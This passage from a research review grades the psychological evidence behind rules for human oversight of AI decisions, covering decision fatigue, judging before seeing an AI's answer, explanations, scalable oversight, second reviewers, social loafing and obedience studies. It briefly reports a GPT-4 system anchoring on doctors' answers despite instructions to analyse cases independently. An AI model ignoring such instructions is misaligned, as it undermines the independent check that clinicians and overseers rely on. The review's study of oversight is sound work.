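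The release rate did not decline during the sessions after lunch or dinner, even though judges made many decisions in those too. In the half hour after lunch, it was only 0.5 points higher than in the half hour before, with a range of uncertainty from −2 to 3. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a mental resource that runs down during a session and refills with food and rest. The 6-point drops might reflect some kind of fatigue, or differences between cases that the data did not capture.

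The strictest field test comes from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. For *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their analysis plan and had a journal accept it before they got access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint.

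The full dataset covered 231,076 calls, but the main tests used between about 2,800 and 9,600 of them, chosen to make the comparisons fair. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift, who had worked for 6.5 hours on average, took calls alongside nurses who had started about half an hour earlier. Callers reached either group more or less at random. The two groups' urgency ratings differed by only d = 0.05, and the nurses finishing a shift were not reliably more likely to choose their usual rating. Ratings just before and just after a break were also similar. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

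Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People probably phone about different problems at night, so someone looking only at the time of day could mistake this difference for decision fatigue.

An important gap in both studies is that they measured how decisions shifted but not which ones were right. If a tired judge wrongly released some defendants and wrongly detained just as many others, the release rate would not change. In signal detection terms, average release rates and urgency ratings show a change of criterion more easily than a loss of sensitivity. The Swedish test of nurses' usual ratings partly addresses this gap, because a nurse who pays less attention to each caller should fall back on habit more often.

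The evidence for decision fatigue over an ordinary working day is therefore graded "mixed". Many studies report patterns that fit it, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics later in the day, but most had no plan fixed in advance, and the best-designed test found no evidence of it. Andersson and colleagues conclude that general concerns about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy without evidence from the organisation concerned.

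### "Hungry judges" as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found that academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces nevertheless use the parole study's "hungry judges" to argue for automated decision aids in courts. When critics object that an algorithm may be biased, supporters reply that human judges are biased too, and often cite the parole study. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, made this argument in 2017 and also cited a finding that judges' decisions depend on whether the local football team won.

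The study matters to this argument because, if a prisoner's freedom really depended on the judge's last meal, almost any algorithm might seem better than a human judge. Chatziathanasiou warns that a legislature persuaded by the study could introduce an automated system, with its own risks, to fix a problem that may not exist. He concludes from the evidence he discusses that there is no hungry-judge effect. That goes a little too far, because Glöckner's simulations leave part of the drop unexplained. But the study is much too weak to justify replacing or restricting human judgement.

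Researchers still cite the parole result without mentioning these objections. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, published in May 2026, presents it in the introduction as evidence that decision fatigue is real.

Rejecting the study doesn't mean that judges are consistent or unbiased. Supporters of automated aids can still compare a particular system with the judges who would use it, on the same kinds of cases, which would be much more informative than estimating how much lunch affects rulings.

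### Sleep loss and long shifts

Lack of sleep affects people far more reliably than ego depletion does. A 2010 meta-analysis by Julian Lim and David Dinges found that going without sleep for up to two days greatly increased lapses in simple attention, with an effect size of almost 0.8. The effect on reasoning accuracy was small and not statistically significant. A reviewer who has been awake all night may therefore still reason well about a case but miss an alert. The claim that sleep loss causes lapses of attention gets the grade "well replicated".

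Shorter shifts don't always reduce errors. In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one with shorter shifts. But in a larger trial that Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, doctors in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts. Each doctor also had more patients on that schedule, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for this. If an organisation shortens shifts without hiring more reviewers, each reviewer may have to rush, which could cancel out the benefit of more rest.

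### Rules that survive without ego depletion

Most rules about reviewers' time do not need ego depletion, as the table shows.

| Rule | Premise | Grade of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | People make more mistakes when they have less time per case | Well replicated |
| No other tasks during oversight | Divided attention makes people miss failures | Well replicated |
| Limits on night work and very long shifts | Sleep loss causes lapses of attention | Well replicated |
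| Breaks from continuous monitoring | People detect fewer rare signals during a long watch | Well replicated in laboratories, mixed in the field |
| Cool-down periods between demanding decisions | Judgement declines over a run of decisions and recovers after a pause | Mixed |
| Difficult cases only in the morning or after lunch | Rest and food restore the ability to decide | Mixed at best |

The last rule is the easiest to drop because it would complicate schedules and delay urgent cases, and the US and Swedish data give little reason to expect it to improve decisions.

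Cool-down periods are harder to evaluate because the judges and nurses in the large field studies already had regular breaks. The Swedish nurses, for instance, had a 30-minute lunch and one or two shorter breaks in a typical shift. The results suggest that extra breaks would do little to improve decisions in similar jobs, but they don't show that people can work all day without any.

EDPS also gives staff well-being as an aim of cool-down periods, and this aim holds even if the pauses don't improve decisions. A content moderator who has just watched a video of a killing should get a pause even if it won't make the next decision more accurate. An institution could reasonably keep the rule for this reason and apply it to distressing cases rather than to every high-stakes decision.

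None of these rules does much to stop people from approving things out of habit. Someone who clicks through hundreds of approval prompts may stop reading them, even when well rested.

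## Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer

Reviewers find it harder to approve out of habit when they must first give their own answer. The EDPS briefing therefore recommends that they record a judgement before they see the system's output. Many public bodies show reviewers the output first. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, and an official then clicks a button to confirm or change the estimate. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

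Officials may be partly right to agree that often. If the system rates most prisoners as low risk and few of those reoffend, officials should usually agree with it. The 3.2% doesn't show what the officials would have decided on their own.

### Anchoring

The premise is that reviewers who see the AI's answer first stay too close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first figure they encounter and adjust it too little. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then ask everyone to estimate its height. Those given the higher figure give much higher estimates.

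In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated four questions of this kind with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects replicated, each with a d above 1 and larger than in the original study. Anchoring deserves the grade "well replicated".

The figures in these experiments carry almost no information, whereas an AI system's answer usually carries some, so a reviewer who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiments also don't test whether judging first helps. A reviewer who judges first still sees the AI's answer before making a final decision, and might then abandon a good first judgement or cling to a bad one that has itself become an anchor.

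### What happens to the final decision

Agudo and colleagues tested both orders in a simplified version of the Catalan procedure. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and its rating in the third case contradicted the statements. About half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest afterwards.

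In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong one. Anchoring predicts this difference. But after the first group saw the AI's rating, its share of right answers fell to 43%, and the remaining gap of 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's rating, while 32 ended up with "medium", so the wrong answer seems mostly to have made people unsure.

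The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong about three of them. People who judged before seeing the AI's ratings again made better initial judgements, by 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale, and again lost that advantage once they saw the ratings.

Professionals may behave differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from a real AI system. Eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. They agreed with the AI slightly less often than the other eleven (on 89% of findings against 91%). They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

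The two groups were almost equally accurate, but overall accuracy is a weak measure here. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have been right 93% of the time. The findings on which radiologists usually agree are more informative. When the AI was wrong about one of these, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time and the others 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Judging first may therefore have helped a little when the AI was wrong and hurt a little when it was right, though with 19 people neither difference is certain. The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the small loss mattered more for overall accuracy.

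*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors worked on difficult diagnoses with a version of the language model GPT-4, either seeing the AI's opinion first or giving their own first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging by the transcripts, the AI also seemed to anchor on the doctors' answers, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. A system that is supposed to give an independent opinion should therefore not be shown the reviewer's answer beforehand.

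The most direct test of oversight used an AI system that gradually failed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, played 40 heart recordings to 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, and told them the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall.

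On the last ten recordings, the physicians who judged first did worse. That reversal may not mean much, because the gap has a standard error of about 7 points and the researchers had also paired those recordings with the wrong images. But the experiment provides no evidence that judging first protects people from a failing system.

| Experiment | Measure | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
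| Agudo and colleagues, first | Right final rating when the AI was wrong | 43% | 37% |
| Agudo and colleagues, second | Right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, with its ratings visible | 31% | 30% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Right answers on all findings | 90% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues | Score on diagnostic cases | 82% | 85% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Right answers in the last block, where the AI was always wrong | 52% | 65% |

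An earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen was more favourable. People predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial, and those who made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate, but Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal. The claim that judging first improves final decisions therefore gets the grade "mixed". The newer experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit, though most were too small to rule out a modest one.

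The extra time needed to judge first also varies. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average in either order. The US doctors averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raises the second figure to 723 seconds and makes the difference statistically significant. At that pace, a doctor would finish about 40 cases in eight hours instead of 46.

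### Cognitive forcing

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Other forms include checklists and enforced delays. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 online participants. People looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

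Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

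Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong (d = 0.66), but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing did not raise accuracy overall. Since three quarters of the suggestions were right, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on meals where the AI was right from about 72% to 67%. That small loss on most meals nearly cancelled out the large gain on the rest. Forcing could still be worthwhile for a hospital or a benefits agency if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

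The experiment has some limits as evidence for judging first. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work as well as recording an answer. The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, and the researchers excluded 49 of the 260 they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't in the photo. People also tended to do better when the AI's suggestion was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less, which could be a problem for an employer who wants staff to keep using it.

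Later tests have been less encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues had participants judge first as a form of cognitive forcing and found no benefit. Agudo and colleagues found no benefit in the final decisions. But neither team repeated the meal experiment, and the tasks differ a great deal. The evidence on whether cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance is mixed.

### Fast and slow thinking

Buçinca and colleagues based their designs on the theory that people think in two modes, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and reliant on shortcuts, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but a moment's checking shows it costs 5. According to the theory, reviewers approve wrong outputs because they stay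 in the fast mode, and friction switches them to the slow one.

In a well-known 2007 experiment, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles like the one about the bat and ball, and those who read them in a faint, hard-to-read font solved more. This seemed to show that a small difficulty is enough to make people think more carefully. If this were reliable, an agency could make its reviewers more careful just by changing the font on their screens.

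In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The claim that such fonts make people reason better therefore gets the grade "failed". An agency that used them would probably annoy its staff without improving their reasoning.

Other methods of encouraging reflection have done better. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short training exercise in which people answer three trick questions, learn why the tempting answers are wrong and write down what they learned. The exercise improved their scores on a test of similar puzzles, but that result doesn't show whether it would help anyone notice a wrong AI output.

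The font result doesn't count against cognitive forcing, which requires people to do something, or at least wait, rather than read unclear text. Buçinca and colleagues measured people's answers, not which mode of thought produced them, so the difference between 8% and 27% doesn't depend on the theory of two modes being right.

This has at least one other good explanation. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Accepting a suggestion immediately saves a lot of work, but someone who has already had to solve the problem saves much less by accepting it. If this is right, an organisation could make checking easier, or reward people for doing it well, instead of requiring them to answer first.

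### Explanations as a remedy

Evidence is inconsistent on whether reviewers spot more wrong outputs when the system explains its reasoning, as many designers hope they will. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. The AI's recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices worse than with no AI.

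In five studies with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people work with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This may explain some of the failures in other studies. People have little reason to read an explanation closely if verifying it takes as much work as solving the original problem, and its presence may simply make the system look competent.

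A newer study shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI system that was right half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. People who found the system more transparent switched more often to its answers, both right and wrong. The researchers attribute many of the switches to wrong answers to greater trust in the system and a feeling that it was responsible for the outcome.

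However, the researchers could not randomise how transparent the system seemed to each person, and people who are inclined to trust AI may both rate it as transparent and follow its advice more. The randomised comparison gave less striking results. Explanations had a correlation of 0.04 with helpful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones, and with 200 people both could be due to chance.

The claim that explanations reduce over-reliance therefore gets the grade "mixed". The maze studies suggest that an agency could judge an explanation by whether it lets a reviewer check the output quickly. A reviewer can check "Refused because the March payslip shows income above the limit" by opening the payslip, but can't quickly check a decision from a chart showing that income contributed 43% to it.

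### When reviewers know less than the system

All of these measures are harder when the reviewer could not have answered the question alone. This is the central problem of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Confirmation bias*, named after the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

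In the first study, 192 people gave an initial answer to each of four questions, discussed it with a chatbot and then answered again. Half of them also read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers. The researchers hoped that considering the opposite view would protect them against confirmation bias. Those who read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference, and neither group beat the AI alone. The arguments seemed to help when the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

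The second study gave people much more time. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial probability, read the AI's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online and then gave a final probability. Half of them also got research suggestions from the same AI. The suggestions did not help, as people who got them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. For the questions the AI had got wrong, legal, medical and language experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

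After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Good research should lower average confidence across all the wrong answers, because it would expose some of the errors, although a single person can reasonably become a little more confident after a search that turns up no objection.

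Confirmation bias could plausibly explain why it didn't, but the study can't establish this, because everyone who researched the questions had already seen the AI's answer. The AI may instead have been wrong on the same questions where easily found sources mislead everyone. People's own research was still of some use, since they moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

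Participants in both studies stated a view before they saw the AI's answer, but this gave them little protection. In the first study, their initial answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Sticking to a first judgement helps only if the reviewer knows enough to make a good one.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they asked the chatbot little or nothing, but the longer conversations may not have done any harm, since harder questions probably led to more discussion. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works well as long as the person knows things that the AI doesn't, but it gives no protection against the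 AI's mistakes on questions where the person has to defer.

### Keeping the first judgement

Recording reviewers' first judgements can be useful to the organisation even if judging first doesn't improve their final decisions. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians' unaided accuracy stayed about the same while the AI got worse, yet only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards noticing the decline. Someone who compared the physicians' first judgements with the AI's answers could have detected it.

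Suppose that reviewers are right 75% of the time on their own, that each case has two possible answers and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree with it in 30% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree with it in 50% of cases. An increase that large would show up within a few hundred cases, even if no reviewer suspected a fault. Reviewers would need to record a first judgement for only a random sample of cases, so this would take little time.

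The record also lets someone else settle disagreements. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, two thirds of the people who judged first had the right answer before they saw the AI's wrong one, and many of them then gave it up. The researchers suggest that a person make the initial decision, the AI give a second opinion, and an independent auditor or committee resolve any conflict. They did not test this arrangement, which depends on the auditor or committee catching errors that the first reviewer and the AI would have let through.

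## Adding a second reviewer

The four-eyes principle requires two people to check the same decision. It works as intended only if the second person catches errors that the first one missed.

### The rule in the EDPS checklist and the AI Act

EDPS recommends in its checklist that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as a disciplinary proceeding. Institutions should also record how often reviewers disagree and have a documented way to break ties. The EDPS briefing describes two versions of this oversight. In a sequential check, the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In a parallel check, both decide at the same time without knowing each other's answers.

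The AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will apply from December 2027. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in those areas.

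According to Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Neither the rule nor the recital expressly bars the second person from seeing the first one's verdict, so a deployer could argue that a sequential check counts as "separate".

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

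Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both reviewers, so together they catch 91%. Engineers use the same reasoning when they install a backup pump.

Two reviewers may each try less hard because each knows the other is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. If each catches a quarter fewer errors, the individual catch rate falls to 52.5% and the joint rate to 77%.

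Reviewers can also share blind spots. Suppose both are unable to recognise the same 20% of errors, perhaps because the file they see lacks a crucial document. A reviewer who catches 70% of all errors therefore catches 87.5% of the recognisable ones. Two such reviewers would catch 98% of the recognisable errors, but only 79% of all errors.

| Situation | Each reviewer catches | Both together catch |
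|---|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 70% | 91% |
| Each catches a quarter fewer errors | 52.5% | 77% |
| Neither can recognise 20% of the errors | 70% | 79% |
| Both problems | 52.5% | 71% |

When both problems occur, the pair is barely better than one reviewer working alone at full effort. Shared blind spots are likely in biometric identification. A face-recognition system searches its database for the face most like the one on camera, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes, who may fool both reviewers.

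Adding still more people can lower overall reliability. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### Do people check less when they share the job?

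Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants had two other tasks and could also check an automated system's diagnoses by opening the underlying readings. Half had sole responsibility for these checks. The researchers told the others that a partner was doing the same checks and that only the team's result counted.

People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as many as people working alone, and had chosen diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain. With 18 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the other half was real.

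The system in that experiment never failed, so the researchers could count only how often people checked it. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' results were combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

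If two people's misses are independent, a 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of adding a second person only when someone working alone catches at least 89% of failures. If people working alone caught fewer than that, either partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the remaining advantage.

The usual explanation for social loafing is that people try on a shared task only if they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. In a 1993 meta-analysis, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams linked stronger loafing to four conditions: nobody can evaluate individual contributions, the task seems unimportant, a co-worker performs well, and the contributions duplicate each other. All four could apply to someone who routinely countersigns a competent colleague's approvals.

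The AI Act partly addresses the first condition. Under Article 12(3), the system's logs must identify the people who verified each biometric match, but logging their names doesn't give them feedback. To use the remedy from the 2018 experiments, a deployer would also have to find out which verdicts were right and tell reviewers in advance that they will get their own results.

Other research gives reason for caution. In Skitka and colleagues' flight-task experiment on automation bias training, two-person crews made as many errors as individuals, and a 2001 study of aircrews found no obvious advantage for teams either. In hospitals, a second person often checks a drug before a nurse gives it to a patient. Human Reliability, a consultancy, describes a 2020 systematic review that found insufficient evidence that these double checks reduce medication errors or harm. The checks may still work,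 but the evidence is weak for such a common practice.

The evidence that people check automation less carefully when they share the job is mixed. Several experiments support the claim, but most of the direct tests are small and come from one research group in Berlin. In a related experiment by members of that group, people who packed gift bags with a human or robot partner performed as well as they did alone.

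### Checking after a colleague or a robot

Another weakness of a sequential check is that the second reviewer sees a lower rate of errors. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the first reviewer removes 70 of the errors, only about 3% of the remaining outputs are wrong. The low-prevalence effect then makes the second reviewer more reluctant to object. In a parallel check, both reviewers see the original 10% error rate.

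In 2022, Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often. As a result, they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

A robot can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five after that. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

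Both groups inspected each image by moving a small window of sharp focus over a blurred picture. They spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about 90% of its area. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students working after the robot were looking without paying full attention. If so, an employer could not detect the problem from how long a reviewer kept a file open or how far they scrolled.

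However, the experiment is weak evidence for social loafing. The difference appears to be significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores effects in the unexpected direction, and would fall just short of the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rarity of unmarked defects could explain the result too, because students working after the robot had none to find until the last quarter, while those working alone had 24 to find in every quarter.

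The robot and the student together still did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If students left those marks in place and found 3.3 more, the team caught about 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. The apparent loss of attention led the team to miss about one more of the 96 defects.

### The bribery experiment that EDPS cites

The study EDPS cites for the four-eyes principle is Schikora's corruption experiment, mentioned earlier. In it, 192 participants in Munich played a game for real money, each as either a client or an official. The client could send a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the bribe could then do the client a favour, at a small cost to the official and a much larger cost to the public, or keep the money and do nothing. The public cost fell on other participants or on a donation to the charity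 Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions did not mention corruption.

In some versions, two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they did not agree after that, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

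With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals went through. If two such officials had decided independently, the veto should have reduced this to about 6% (0.25 × 0.25), or somewhat more because officials were more likely to cooperate when the bribe was large. Instead, the share rose to 47% when each official received the full bribe and to 42% when they split it.

The two officials initially disagreed about whether to do the favour in 32% of cases when each received the full amount and 39% when they split it. The corrupt deal still went through in 73% and 53% of those cases, respectively. More than half of the statements in their messages argued for strategies to earn more, while about 12% mentioned the effect on others. Pairs seem to have been better than individuals at working out that doing the favour in return for a generous bribe would lead to further bribes.

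Schikora's bribery experiment provides no evidence about whether a second reviewer catches honest mistakes. Its second official earned money by giving up the veto, whereas reviewers usually don't profit from a mistake. A radiologist, for example, gains nothing when a colleague misses a tumour. The officials could also persuade each other, while the checks in the EDPS checklist are meant to be independent.

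A second reviewer may have the same incentive to approve as the first. In the Robodebt scandal, management rewarded the number of debt notices more than their accuracy. A second employee with the same targets would have had the same reason to approve the notices.

The evidence that a second decision-maker reduces corruption is mixed. A later study, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), applied the four-eyes principle to the side offering the bribe. This had no effect when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, but the second person was on the side receiving the bribe.

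### The bystander effect

A better-known reason to doubt shared responsibility is the bystander effect, the claim that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, but was a recording. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear it had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

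These numbers do not show that a victim is worse off with more witnesses. If two witnesses act independently and each has a 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 86%. With five witnesses who each have a 31% chance, it is 84%. Both are close to the 85% chance that a single witness helps.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined decades of research and found that the presence of others makes a person less likely to help on average, but that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who were with someone else. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%.

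In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of real public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten conflicts, and usually three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Someone was more likely to help when more people were present. The researchers could not control who was there, so the footage doesn't show what effect an extra bystander would have. It also came from nightlife areas, so it doesn't show how people behave in other emergencies.

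The claim that a person is less likely to help when others are present gets the grade "mixed", because the effect depends so much on the situation. The claim that victims are less likely to get help in a crowd has much weaker support, and the camera footage suggests they are more likely to get it.

The case against relying on shared review doesn't depend on whether bystanders help. Bystanders face a sudden emergency that nobody assigned to them, while reviewers do routine work assigned by their employer. Cymek's experiments measured that kind of routine work directly, and their results would hold even if the bystander effect were false. Likewise, finding that strangers help each other outside a bar doesn't show that two reviewers will both read a file carefully.

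### When the reviewers disagree

Because Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm a match, either one can block it. This stops more false matches but also rejects more true ones. Reviewer A from the first section has a sensitivity of 1 and checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. The table shows what other arrangements would achieve if every reviewer were equally able, worked independently and did not loaf.

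| Arrangement | Errors caught | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 69 | 278 | 1 |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 90 | 470 | 2 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 77 | 204 | 2.4 |
| One reviewer with twice the time | 76 | 216 | 2 |

If either reviewer can block an output, the second one catches 21 more errors and raises 192 more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off when acting on a false match could jail an innocent person, but a poor one when rejecting a correct output does serious harm.

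A tie-breaking process like the one in the EDPS checklist reduces the false alarms, but in this example the third reviewer has to judge 427 of the 1,000 outputs and wrongly overrules some justified objections. The institution should also record the first two verdicts before the reviewers talk to each other, because Schikora's officials often gave up a justified objection while reaching agreement.

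One reviewer with twice the time does almost as well as three people, provided that doubling the time also doubles the independent evidence. An organisation that can afford a second reviewer should therefore also test whether giving the first reviewer more time would work better.

Extra time is less useful when the reviewer lacks the knowledge or information to recognise an error. A second reviewer can help if they know or see something different. For a biometric match, the second reviewer could work from the original footage instead of the cropped image the system selected.

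## Giving reviewers the authority to refuse

Someone who spots an error still has to act on it, however many people check the decision. The EDPS warns that reviewers may not override a system's output because they fear the consequences, particularly if the output later turns out to be right. It therefore wants organisations to let reviewers override a system without fear of open or subtle reprisals. The premise is that authority or group pressure otherwise stops people from objecting to errors they have noticed.

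Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the Stanford prison experiment and Solomon Asch's conformity experiments are classic studies of such pressure. Psychology courses often teach them together, but they have held up very differently.

### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962, Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each participant acted as a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. In most versions he sat in another room and cried out in pain, then stopped responding. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue.

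In the first version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and most produced less obedience than the well-known 65%. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed, and a majority obeyed in only eight versions. The differences between versions are more useful for designing oversight than the average.

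| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
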